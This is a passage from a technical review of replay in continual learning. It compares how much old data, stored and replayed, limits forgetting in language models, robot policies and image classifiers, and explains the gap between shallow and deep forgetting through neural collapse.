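In another respect, the runs look different from the two-weight model, because the pretraining loss rose steadily during fine-tuning and replay slowed the rise without producing a visible recovery. This is possibly because the model's error on new text never becomes small enough for the replayed data to have the larger effect on the weights. If so, the protection may come mostly from directions in which the old loss is steep, where even a 1% share of old data affects the weights strongly.

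### How much distinct old text this takes

A 1% replay share can require very little old text. In one of Bethune and colleagues' runs, the model performed best on the new domain after about 1,800 steps. By then it had trained on about 600,000 tokens of old text, or roughly 0.01% of the tokens it had processed in pretraining.

One experiment tested whether a fixed store of this kind would be enough by limiting the smallest model's old text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens, while keeping the replay share at 1%. A very small store worked as well as a large one when the model had little new text and training was short. With a lot of new text, the model saw the stored passages many times and began to memorise them, and forgetting increased. The amount of old text to keep therefore depends on how long the new training will last.

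### Robot policies with small buffers

Robot experiments clearly show the difference between stored fraction and replay share. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested π0 and GR00T N1.5, two models with about 3 billion parameters each that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The models learned sequences of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove. The buffer kept 10, 100 or 1,000 recorded moments per task, about 0.2%, 2% or 20% of each task's data. At every size, the buffer supplied half of the training samples.

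The researchers measured how far the success rate on a task fell, averaged over all later stages of training. The table averages this drop over three of the four sets of tasks and compares the two large models with three small ones of 15 to 26 million parameters, trained mostly from scratch.

| Stored fraction | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 58 points | 75 points | 60 to 78 points |
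| 2% | 12 points | 18 points | 46 to 52 points |
| 20% | 0 points | 2 points | 10 to 26 points |

The researchers say that the pretrained models often forget nothing with a 2% buffer, but these averages show a clear loss. Forgetting was close to zero only at 20%. The fourth set, which has the most varied scenes and goals, was harder. With a 2% buffer, success there fell by 23 points for π0 and 53 for GR00T. A 0.2% buffer could be almost useless. On one set, GR00T lost 75.0 points with it and 75.2 without any replay.

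The comparison with small models doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. GR00T's vision and language parts stayed frozen, and π0 trained its language part only through small added matrices, which limited how much training could change either model. A fairer test compared the π0 architecture with and without pretraining. With a 20% buffer, neither version forgot much, but the pretrained one succeeded in 86% of attempts and the one trained from scratch in only 66%. As the buffer shrank, the difference in forgetting grew in the pretrained version's favor. Model size may also help. Among versions trained from scratch, forgetting fell from 11 points in the smallest to below zero in the largest, meaning that later training slightly improved performance on the old tasks.

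π0 could quickly relearn much of what it had forgotten. After training it on the next task with a buffer of 0.2% of the old data, the researchers combined parts of the model from before and after that training. Performance on the old task fell more with the later vision and language part than with the later movement part. They then retrained π0 on the old task, starting from the later vision and language part, and it regained its best success rate in 6% to 11% of the original training time. A small transformer needed 33% to 187%. This fits the view that pretrained models often lose access to a skill before they lose the skill itself, although the retraining used all of the old task's data.

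### Small buffers in image classification

The idea that very few examples can help is older than large language models. In 2019, Chaudhry and colleagues reported that storing one image per class raised average accuracy by 7 to 17 points over methods without a buffer. Their explanation is that data from the new tasks acts as a regulariser, which keeps the network from fitting the stored images too closely. One image per class was not sufficient, though, because accuracy was still rising at 13, the largest buffer they tried. By 2022, De Lange and colleagues treated a buffer of about 2% as a normal setting for CIFAR-10.

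Dipu and colleagues later measured how many stored examples ResNet-18, a convolutional network, needs to reach a fixed standard when each task has its own output layer. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and trained a network on each of the 20 ordered pairs of tasks in separate runs. Without replay, accuracy on the first task fell by 29 points on average.

They then increased the buffer in steps of 25 images until the network lost less than a tenth of its original accuracy. The median buffer was 100 images and the largest was 325. Each task has 10,000 training images, so these buffers held 1% and 3.25% of a task's data. The standard is fairly loose, because a network that starts at 95% accuracy would pass at 86%. The test also covers only one task switch, in the easier task-incremental setting.

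Before training on the second task, Dipu and colleagues measured how well the network's existing features suited it. Networks with a better match tended to forget less (correlation −0.79), but the match did not predict how large a buffer was needed (correlation 0.01). The first 25 images helped most in the task pairs with the most forgetting, partly because those pairs had more accuracy to regain. The closest result for transformers comes from Redman and colleagues, who nearly eliminated forgetting on symbolic puzzles by storing 1% of the old data.

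### What the favourable results depend on

All of these results depend on the model having enough capacity for both tasks. The two-weight model succeeds because it has a spare weight, and the formula for language models predicts less forgetting as the number of parameters grows. In the saturated model of Marek and colleagues, some forgetting remained even with replay.

The tasks must also be compatible, meaning that one model can give the right answers to both, but they don't have to be similar. Generated maths problems are very unlike web text, yet 1% replay removed almost all of the forgetting that replay could affect.

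The strongest results in language and robotics come from pretrained models. Pretraining gives a model features that suit many tasks, so a few old examples may be enough to keep those features in use. It isn't necessary, since most of the small image networks trained from scratch also benefited from tiny buffers. But in the robot experiments, models without pretraining needed far more stored data to limit forgetting to the same level.

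Almost all of these studies measure forgetting as an average loss or accuracy, which can hide many changed answers, as in the tests by Cho and colleagues. An average over web text is even less sensitive to the loss of rare skills. If a skill affects one token in 10,000 and the loss on those tokens rises by 5 nats, the average rises by only 0.0005 nats, too little to notice beside the 0.11 nats in the arXiv example.

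## Where one per cent is not enough: new languages, new domains and long sequences

A 1% replay share worked well in language-model runs, but those runs used at most 30 million tokens of new text. Continued pretraining on a new language or profession can use billions, and researchers working at that scale usually replay a much larger share. In a long sequence of tasks, the same replay share is also split among more earlier tasks, so each one is replayed less.

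### Billions of tokens of new text

Ibrahim and colleagues tried replay shares from 0.5% to 50% when moving from the Pile to newer English text, and from 1% to 50% when moving to German. They settled on 5% for English and 25% for German, which suggests that a larger shift in the data needs more replay. German benchmarks could not have guided the choice, because the average score after German training stayed between 24.8% and 25.4% at every share from 1% to 50%. A model trained only on the Pile scored 24.4%, and guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%.

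Thede, Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models in *Replay on Demand*. They continued pretraining Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, on about 5 billion tokens of either legal or German text. Nvidia has released pretraining data for the model, so the researchers could replay text from its original training. Every run in the table below had a budget of about 12 billion training tokens, so replayed text took the place of new text.

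They measured forgetting both as the rise in loss on 14 categories of old text and as the drop in accuracy on four groups of benchmarks. Both measures count an improvement as zero, so a gain in one category or group cannot offset a loss in another.

| New text | Replay share | Loss on new text | Rise in old loss | Drop in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 nats | 12.2 points |
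| Legal | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 nats | 6.7 points |
| Legal | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 nats | 5.5 points |
| Legal | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 nats | 3.6 points |
| German | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 nats | 9.6 points |
| German | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 nats | 6.7 points |
| German | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 nats | 4.9 points |
| German | 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 nats | 2.9 points |

On legal text, a 10% replay share removed 77% of the rise in loss on the old data, but more than half of the drop in benchmark accuracy remained. Larger shares reduced forgetting further but increasingly hurt performance on the new domain. The experiment did not test shares below 10%, but the trend makes it unlikely that 1% would be enough.

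Much of the shortfall in the new domain came from the limited number of training tokens. When Thede and colleagues trained with a 65% share on German for about twice as many tokens, the loss on German fell from 1.872 to 1.808, while the rise in loss on the old data stayed at 0.051 nats. But the drop in benchmark accuracy grew from 2.9 to 3.9 points, so the extra training still weakened some of the model's old abilities.

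The amount of new text probably explains part of the difference from the 1% results. In the formula that Bethune and colleagues fitted for arXiv papers, the part of forgetting that replay can reduce becomes about 4.6 times as large when the new text grows from 30 million to 5 billion tokens. This is only a rough guide, because 5 billion tokens is far outside the range they tested.

The relative size of the two corpora matters too. Nemotron's pretraining used about 20 trillion tokens, so joint training in natural proportions would give the old text 4,000 times the weight of the new. A 20% replay share gives the old text a quarter of the weight of the new. If the model cannot fit both corpora perfectly, even a large replay share strongly favours the new one.

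### Letting old and new text compete for each batch

A fixed share also has to be chosen in advance, before anyone knows how much the model will forget. Thede and colleagues let the share vary during training by scoring every candidate passage x:

score(x) = current model's loss on x − reference model's loss on x

For old text, the reference is the pretrained model, so the score measures how much the model has forgotten. For new text, the reference is a copy trained on the new corpus alone until it stopped improving, so the score estimates how much the model still has to learn. The invented example below has four candidates and room for two.

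| Candidate | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German news article | 2.30 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| Old web page | 2.60 | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| German list of serial numbers | 3.00 | 2.90 | 0.10 |
| Old maths textbook | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The news article and the web page go into the batch. The serial numbers have the highest loss, but even a model specialised in German cannot predict them, so training on them would teach little. The textbook does not need to be replayed yet.

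In the real runs, each step scored about 2,048 passages, half old and half new, and trained on the 1,024 with the highest scores. All the old passages scored zero at the start, because the current model was still the pretrained one. The share of old passages in the batch then rose as the model forgot old text and had less left to learn from the new. Late in training, it was 19% to 32%, depending on the model and domain.

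On legal text, the replay share averaged 21%. The loss on old text rose by 0.071 nats, compared with 0.125 at a fixed 10% share, and the loss on legal text was the same. But this run replayed twice as much old text as the 10% run. A fixed 20% share is a fairer comparison, and the rise there was only slightly larger, at 0.082 nats.

The result on German is more impressive. With an average replay share of 24%, the loss on old data rose by 0.073 nats, slightly less than the 0.077 with a fixed 32% share. The loss on German was also lower, at 1.788 compared with 1.813.

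Thede and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences may be noise. They also tested parts of the method with the average share of replay held constant. Replaying the most-forgotten passages at a fixed share did little better than random replay. Most of the reduction in forgetting appeared when old and new passages competed directly, which let the amount of replay change during training.

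The method worked less well with Qwen3.5-9B, for which the researchers had to replay Nemotron's data in place of Qwen's own training data. The German run replayed 16% on average and raised the loss on the substitute text by 0.028 nats, less than the 0.035 at a fixed 17% share, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 6.1 points, more than the 5.2 at the fixed share. Qwen had not trained on this exact mixture, so it could lower its loss by learning the substitute text without recovering its old abilities.

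Scoring twice as many passages as the model trains on also takes extra computation, as does training the reference model. A smaller model can do much of the scoring. When the researchers recorded the batches chosen by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained a 35-billion-parameter one on them, the loss on old data rose by 0.024 nats, compared with 0.027 with a fixed 32% replay share and 0.483 without replay.

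### Uneven losses across categories and questions

An average rise of 0.1 nats can come from a small rise in every category of old text or a large rise in a few. To find out which, Thede and colleagues plotted the forgetting that remained in each category with replay against the forgetting without it, and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means that replay reduced forgetting by the same amount in every category, so the most vulnerable categories are still as far behind the others as they were without replay.

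For Nemotron on German, the slope was 0.93 with replay fixed at 17%, 0.78 with it fixed at 32%, and 0.39 when old and new text competed for selection. If the loss without replay rose by 0.6 nats on one category and 0.2 on another, the fitted lines imply that the 0.4-nat gap would shrink to about 0.37 with 17% replay, 0.31 with 32%, and 0.16 with competing selection.

The selection did this by replaying the web text most vulnerable to forgetting at up to 2.1 times its share of the old data, and well-retained material such as maths textbooks at less than its share. Fixed replay was less uneven with Qwen3.5-9B on German, where the slopes were 0.50 and 0.41, but selection still lowered the slope to 0.15.

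Even a category average can hide changes in individual answers. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a further stage of training, question by question. They counted answers that changed from right to wrong as forgetting, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. For questions with k options, that number is

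(1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a_before and a_after are the two accuracies. The first factor estimates how often the earlier model was right by luck, and the second is how often the later model was wrong.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% because 14% of answers change from right to wrong and 4% change from wrong to right. The formula gives (0.20 / 3) × 0.30, or 2%, as the share of answers expected to go from right to wrong by chance. Subtracting this leaves a corrected forgetting of 12%, compared with a 10-point fall in average accuracy. The correction assumes that the two models guess independently. If they tend to make the same guesses, it subtracts too much and understates the forgetting.

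Harmon and colleagues class forgetting as low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. Further pretraining on code or maths caused low to moderate forgetting across subjects, with more in the maths models than in the code models. Instruction tuning caused a similar amount overall, but forgetting was highest in culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason caused mostly low forgetting, though it was moderate for knowledge and high for culture, while performance in maths and logic improved greatly.

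Not all of these changes reflect lost knowledge. Some specialised models followed the prompt poorly, and one kind answered factual questions with code that contained the answer. The study also compares finished models whose developers chose the training data, so it cannot show how much replay would have prevented the losses. But it does show that a replay mixture needs to cover culture and factual knowledge as well as the skills that developers usually advertise.

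### More tasks from the same buffer

If the replay share stays constant, each old task gets a smaller part of it as tasks accumulate. When 1% of a batch is split equally among 14 earlier tasks, each gets about 0.07% of the batch.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on 15 text-generation tasks in sequence, with 1,000 training examples each. Averaged over several task orders, the final score was 8.2 without replay and 34.6 with ordinary replay from a buffer holding 2% of each task's data, or 20 examples. Joint training scored 48.2. Their own method, which controls when replay happens and also penalises changes to the weights, gave these scores for one order:

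| Stored fraction | Final average score |
|---|---|
| 2% | 42.5 |
| 5% | 43.5 |
| 10% | 43.9 |
| 50% | 46.4 |

A 2% buffer recovered much of the loss, but storing half of all the data improved the result further. The researchers then shuffled these tasks with 15 others to make a sequence of 30. With their method, backward transfer averaged −10.8 points on the long sequence, compared with −2.9 and −5.0 on the two shorter ones. The mix of task types may explain part of the difference.

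Even heavy replay of all earlier data can fall well short of joint training. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model six sets of 500 facts. The model stored each weight in 4 bits, and their method allowed only changes small enough to round back to the same stored value. In the replay run, they kept every earlier sentence and drew half of each later task's training material from earlier tasks.

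| Training | First task's recall, as a share of what it first learned | Recall over all 3,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no replay of earlier tasks | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| In sequence, half replay | 84.8% | 31.0% |
| All facts at once | not applicable | 61.2% |

Replay preserved most of what the model had learned, but final recall was still only about half that of joint training. Forgetting explains little of this gap. The model recalled 54.8% of the first set of facts just after training on it, but only 18.5% of the sixth set just after training on that. These initial scores averaged 33% over the six tasks, so perfect retention would have raised final recall by only about two points. The average was also about 33% without replay, so replay was not the main reason the model learned later tasks poorly.

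The weights' narrow range probably contributed to the loss of plasticity, because later updates pushed more and more weights towards their limits. Ordinary fine-tuning might lose less. All six tasks also used the same sentence templates, so the experiment tested repeated updates rather than a large shift in the data.

### Which examples to store

If the buffer must stay small, choosing better examples might make up for its size. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) stored the examples on which the model had the highest loss. They trained T5, an older language model, on 15 text tasks with 1,000 examples each, using a buffer that held 2% of the data. Final accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 69.1% for reservoir sampling and 76.3% for joint training.

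This three-point gain overstates the value of choosing surprising examples, because their buffer also gave every task an equal number of places, while reservoir sampling did not. They later compared their buffer with a random one balanced in the same way, updating both after each task. They replayed one old example for every four new ones, a replay share of 20%.

| Stored fraction | Balanced random buffer | Highest-loss examples |
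|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| 2% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| 3.3% | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

Selection gained at most 1.5 points, and nothing at the smallest size. Hazard and colleagues also report that in two earlier comparisons, surprising examples did worse than a reservoir sample, possibly because high-loss examples include mislabelled or unusual ones that represent the rest of a task poorly.

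The replay share had a much larger effect than how the old examples were selected or how many were stored. With a 2% random buffer, cutting the share from 33% to 6% lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 66.6%. With the share held at 20%, cutting the stored fraction from 10% to 1% lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. These results support storing about 1% of the old data, but not limiting old data to about 1% of each batch.

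### When to replay them

The timing of replay can also matter. Feng and colleagues replayed old examples at widening intervals, a schedule based on how people forget. They measured time by the total distance the weights had moved, counting the movement over the first 24 steps as one "day", and replayed on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on. With the same total amount of replay, widening intervals scored 42.5, even intervals 40.9 and shrinking intervals 37.2.

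Early replay probably helped because forgetting was fastest at the beginning. The loss on old tasks rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps, but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300. In smaller networks, performance on old tasks also drops suddenly after a task switch.

But early replay is not always best. In *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove for a simplified model that replaying old data after the new task can cause less forgetting than mixing the two, if the tasks are very different. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, however, replaying only at the end scored 40.9, below their widening schedule. Thede and colleagues' competing selection also begins with almost no replay, but it can respond as soon as it detects a loss.

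Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, gave each example its own review schedule, using a rule from flashcard software. The gap between reviews grows from 1 step to 6, 15 and then 38 as long as the model predicts the example well, and returns to 1 when it predicts the example badly. They compared this schedule with random replay at the same nominal 20% share, in continued pretraining on newer Wikipedia text.

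The smaller model, TinyLlama, answered 49.0% of questions about old articles correctly with scheduled replay and 25.2% with random replay. This difference may have little to do with how many facts the model retained. Without replay, it scored 11.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing if the questions had four options, so it had probably stopped answering in a valid format.

Scheduled replay was also oddly sensitive to the replay share, scoring 49.6% at a 20% share but only 23.6% at 5% and 23.4% at 35%. A peak that narrow looks more like the result of an unstable training run than a general optimum. With Llama-3.2-3B, scheduling raised the score from 46.2% to 51.6%, which is suggestive but not conclusive on 500 questions.

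Changing how the weights are updated can also help. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) combined replay with a method that takes several ordinary training steps, then moves the weights only part of the way to the result. This favours directions in which the gradients of successive batches agree, so when the batches contain both old and new text, it favours steps that help with both. They found that the method improved both retention and new learning across model sizes, with negligible extra computation. Researchers using it with replay still have to choose the share of old text.

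### Comparing the results

Studies that favour very little replay differ from those that favour more in what they count, how far the data shifts, and what they measure.

| Study | Old data | Shift | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | Replay share 1% | Web text to 9 million tokens of scientific papers | Rise in old loss | 0.11 nats, against 0.27 without replay |
| Redman and colleagues | Stored fraction 1% | Closely related symbolic puzzles | Accuracy on earlier puzzles | Almost no forgetting |
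| Dipu and colleagues | Stored fraction 1% (median needed) | Two image classes to two others | Accuracy on the first task | Less than a tenth of it lost |
| Hazard and colleagues | Stored fraction 1%, replay share 20% | 15 text tasks | Final average accuracy | 71.5%, against 76.3% for joint training |
| Feng and colleagues | Stored fraction 2% | 15 text-generation tasks | Final average score | 42.5, against 48.2 for joint training |
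| Ibrahim and colleagues | Replay share 5% | Older to newer English, 300 billion tokens | Loss on old and new text | The share they chose |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Replay share 25% | English to German, 200 billion tokens | Loss on old and new text | The share they chose |
| Thede and colleagues | Replay share 10% | General to legal text, about 5 billion tokens | Rise in old loss | 0.125 nats, against 0.553 without replay |
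| Thede and colleagues | Replay share 17% | General to German text, about 5 billion tokens | Rise in old loss | 0.122 nats, against 0.407 without replay |
| Liu and colleagues | Stored fraction 100%, replay share 50% | Six sets of 500 facts | Recall of all facts | 31.0%, against 61.2% for joint training |

The arXiv and legal results contradict each other less than the percentages suggest. In both, a modest share of replay removed more than half of the forgetting and left a rise in loss of 0.11 to 0.13 nats. The first study presents this as a success because replay took so little extra compute. In the second, the remaining forgetting came with a 6.7-point drop on benchmarks, which many users would want to reduce.

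A small buffer is also easier to justify than a small replay share. Many of the small buffers that worked supplied a fifth to a half of every batch, so the model trained on the old tasks often. Bethune and colleagues got good results with a 1% share, but their runs were short and the old text they replayed did not repeat.

The most direct evidence on a 1% replay share in longer runs comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who tried it over hundreds of billions of tokens and chose a larger share for both English and German. Thede and colleagues used much stronger models and broader benchmarks, but never tested a share below 10%. Testing shares between 1% and 10% on their setup would show how much of the remaining forgetting depends on the models and how much on the share.

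## What a small buffer preserves: features more than decision boundaries

A model that replays a small buffer in every batch can still perform much worse than one trained on all the tasks jointly. In image classifiers, much of the remaining forgetting is shallow, meaning that the output layer puts the boundaries between classes in the wrong places. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured both shallow forgetting and deep forgetting, the loss of the features themselves, while increasing the stored fraction of old data from zero to 100%. A small buffer removed most of the deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting disappeared only when the buffer held nearly all the old data.

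### Earlier studies with linear probes

As Lanzillotta and colleagues recount, Kengo Murata and colleagues proposed in 2020 to measure forgetting at a hidden layer by retraining all the layers above it on old data. At the last hidden layer, this amounts to a linear probe. Davari, Asadi and colleagues, in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, then compared probes with the model's own outputs, with and without replay. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks, each with its own output layer. A small convolutional network scored about 82% on the first task just after learning it. After all ten tasks, its accuracy on the first was as follows:

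| Stored images per class | Own output layer | Linear probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% | 64.8% | 44.0 points |
| 5 (1%) | 52.1% | 74.2% | 22.1 points |
| 20 (4%) | 61.3% | 76.0% | 14.7 points |

The first five images per class raised the probe's accuracy by 9.4 points, and the next fifteen added only 1.8. The model's own accuracy rose by another 9.2 points with those fifteen. (One caption in the paper gives the buffer sizes per task instead of per class, but the main text consistently gives them per class.)

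Davari and colleagues also repeated the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment in which Ramasesh and colleagues found large changes in the higher layers. The similarity between a ResNet's top-layer activations before and after the second task was 0.22, where 1 means identical. Yet a probe on that layer lost 5.7 points of accuracy on the first task, while the network's own accuracy fell by about 22 points. Activations can therefore change a lot and still hold most of the information about an old task.

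### Ten tasks and every size of buffer

Lanzillotta and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. They also trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on CIFAR-100 and a larger ResNet on CUB-200, which has about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. Both of these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They divided each dataset into ten tasks and tested the task-, domain- and class-incremental settings.

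The buffer kept the same percentage of every task's data, and every batch contained equal numbers of examples from each task seen so far. With 1% of CIFAR-100 stored, the buffer holds 450 images when the tenth task begins, and these make up nine tenths of the training examples during that task. At the paper's training length, the network trains on each stored image about 2,000 times and each new image about 20 times.

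Deep forgetting fell quickly as the buffer grew from zero, and shallow forgetting fell slowly. The gap between them was much smaller when each task had its own output layer, because the model then never has to choose between classes from different tasks. Domain-incremental learning caused about as much deep forgetting as class-incremental learning, which many researchers consider harder. The pretrained networks had almost no deep forgetting at any buffer size, so replay had little to preserve in their features and must have helped mostly at the output layer.

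The researchers trained the probe on all the old data, but the model's own output layer had only the buffer, so the probe had an advantage. The gap in accuracy between them shows how much more accuracy the features would allow if the old data were still available. A new output layer trained on the buffer alone might do no better than the original one.

Some of the high probe accuracy under replay may come from new learning rather than protection from deep forgetting. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, compared two ways of learning image data that arrived in four random portions. In one, they saved a copy of the network after each portion and gave a probe the features of all the copies, so that nothing learned was lost. In the other, they trained a single network on all the data received so far. The single network's features gave higher probe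 accuracy. Hess and colleagues conclude that training on old and new data together produces better features, and that replay brings back some of this benefit.

### Neural collapse

To explain the gap, Lanzillotta and colleagues use neural collapse, a pattern that Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. It appears when a classifier continues training after it already fits its training data:

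1. The features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means move equally far from their common centre and equally far from each other. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
3. The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.

Once their average is subtracted, the means of K classes span only K − 1 dimensions. In a network with 512 features and 100 classes, the output layer then uses 99 dimensions and does not use the other 413. Changing the features in those 413 dimensions does not affect any score, so the training loss has no gradient there and only weight decay still acts on them.

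Lanzillotta and colleagues also found this pattern when they trained networks sequentially on the new data and the buffer together. Pretrained networks showed it much sooner than networks trained from scratch.

### How old classes fade without replay

When a new task begins without replay, the used dimensions soon become those that separate the new classes. The researchers found that the old classes' means fell sharply to near zero in these dimensions, the same level as for classes the network had never seen. On average, the output layer then gives all its classes about the same score for an old image. The remaining differences between the old classes are in the ignored dimensions.

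Weight decay slowly erases that remainder. In the theory, each training step multiplies an old class's mean by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The CIFAR-100 runs used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, which gives a factor of 0.99999. One task took roughly 15,600 steps, so the mean would shrink by about 14% during the next task and by about three quarters over nine tasks. This is a rough estimate, because the formula applies after collapse has set in, and each new task disturbs the collapse. But it fits the earlier evidence that models lose access to old knowledge quickly and lose the knowledge itself much later.

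To measure how well two classes separate, the researchers use a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means, and the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the images of each class spread around its mean. The trace, Tr, adds up the spread over all dimensions. If the means are 4 apart and each class has a total spread of 2, the ratio is 16 / 4 = 4.

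Without replay, the ratio for two old classes after s steps of collapsed training is proportional to

1 / (β / (1 − ηλ)^(2s) + 1)

where β is the squared distance of the current class means from their centre. With weight decay, the power of 1 − ηλ goes to zero, and so does the ratio unless β shrinks as well. Weight decay also has a protective side, since it keeps β from growing too large.

One experiment casts doubt on how well this formula predicts the amount of forgetting. In the class- and task-incremental settings, β grew with each task, apparently because the output weights for new classes started out smaller than the trained ones. Starting the new weights at the same size as the trained ones stopped β from growing but barely changed forgetting or test accuracy.

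### What any buffer guarantees

With replay, the old classes keep a place in the dimensions that the output layer uses. Lanzillotta and colleagues model the features of an old class as a mixture. A fraction π behaves like fully collapsed training data, and the rest behaves like data the network has never seen. π is 0 without a buffer and 1 when the buffer holds everything. After long training with weight decay, the signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to

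r² = π² / (1 − π)²

For any non-empty buffer, r² is above zero, so the old classes never become completely inseparable. But this guarantee is weak when π is small, since r² falls from 1 when π is 0.5 to about 0.012 when π is 0.1. The theory does not predict π from the number of stored images, so the evidence that small buffers are enough comes from the experiments.

The guarantee also requires balanced batches. When old classes make up too little of the training data, their features shrink towards the origin and the output layer can no longer separate them, an effect called minority collapse. This happens when their share falls below a threshold, and a replay share of 1% in class-incremental learning might well be too low. Storing only 1% of the old data avoids the problem if training replays it often enough.

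### Why the output layer still fails

The same collapse that keeps old classes apart hides their true shape from the output layer. Suppose the network gives each image two features, u and v, and the old classes are cats and dogs. After many repetitions, all the stored cats have collapsed to the point (−1, 0) and all the stored dogs to (1, 0). Cats outside the buffer lie evenly along a slanted line from (−1.5, −1) to (0.5, 1). Dogs outside the buffer lie along a parallel line one unit to the right. Many straight boundaries separate the two stored points, including these three:

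| Boundary | Stored images classified correctly | Other images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted between the two lines (u = v) | 100% | 100% |
| Vertical (u = 0) | 100% | 75% |
| Slanted the opposite way (u = −v) | 100% | 62.5% |

Since v is zero for every stored image, the weight on v has no effect on the training loss. All three boundaries can therefore have the same loss, and weight decay favours the vertical one by shrinking that weight. A linear probe trained on all the old images would find the first boundary, because those images vary in v as well as u.

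Lanzillotta and colleagues measured two distortions of this kind. The first is missing covariance. The spread of n images around their mean covers at most n − 1 dimensions, so five stored images per class can show at most four of the directions in which that class varies. Small buffers also collapse more tightly than large ones, which hides more of the spread. The shortfall persisted until the buffer held almost all of the data.

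The second distortion is inflated means. Training pushes the stored images of different classes apart, so their means lie farther from the centre than the means of the full classes. Suppose a new class has its mean at −1 along some line and an old class has its true mean at 1, so the best boundary is at 0. If the stored images put the old mean at 3, a boundary halfway between the two means moves to 1, and about half of the old class falls on the wrong side.

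To see how much each distortion matters, the researchers built classifiers for Tiny-ImageNet from class means and a shared covariance (linear discriminant analysis). Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the true covariance with equal spread in all directions, and fell further when they also replaced the true means with the buffer's. When both the means and the covariance came from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own output layer. Refitting the output layer to the same stored images is therefore unlikely to close the gap.

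A rough calculation in the paper helps explain why adding images to the buffer brings such slow improvement. If the stored images were a random sample, the typical error in a class's estimated mean would be inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so storing 4% of the data instead of 1% would only halve the error. In practice, the network has trained repeatedly on the stored images, so they are not a neutral sample.

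### Limits of the theory

The theory describes the end of long training, when the network fits all its training data. It doesn't cover the first steps after a task switch, when much of the forgetting begins. For partial buffers, the theory assumes a mixture that is exact only when the buffer is empty or holds all the old data. In the experiments, larger buffers moved more of the old classes' variation into the dimensions the output layer uses, which supports the general direction of this assumption.

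Features may also degrade more over longer sequences than results from ten tasks would suggest. Davari and colleagues found that, with 20 tasks of photographs, probe accuracy on the first task declined late in the sequence even with a large buffer. Over 200 tasks, a network trained without replay had higher probe accuracy on the first task than one that stored five images per class. The network without replay used a contrastive loss, which trains it to represent images of the same class similarly and other images differently, so the training loss can affect the features more than a small buffer does.

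### How far this carries over to language models

A language model may choose among 50,000 tokens with only a few thousand features, so its class means cannot all be equally far apart. To imitate this, Lanzillotta and colleagues passed CIFAR-100 images through a layer of ten features. They split the 100 classes into four tasks of 25 and stored 5% of the examples for replay.

| Setting | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
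|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 points | 26.2 points |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 points | 35.1 points |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 points | 14.9 points |

The gap between the two kinds of forgetting persisted, which the researchers take as evidence that the gap does not depend on the exact geometry of neural collapse. But deep forgetting was also severe, so a small buffer may protect features much less well when they are scarce than it did in the main experiments.

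Results from probing real language models are more encouraging. In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) trained BERT, an early language model, on five text-classification datasets in a row without replay, then trained a separate linear probe for each dataset. The probes averaged 75.2% to 76.8% accuracy, depending on the order of the datasets, compared with 78.9% for joint training. Earlier researchers had found that the same kind of model could score almost zero on its first dataset with its original output layer.

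Part of this recovery occurred because each probe had to choose only among the classes of its own dataset, while the original output layer chose among all 33. Tao and colleagues found that without replay, texts from different datasets had moved into overlapping regions of feature space, although the classes within each dataset stayed apart. A stored fraction of 1% and a replay share of 1% were enough to separate the datasets again. In BERT, sparse replay repaired the match between features and output layer by rotating the features of the old texts back towards the output weights, which hardly moved.

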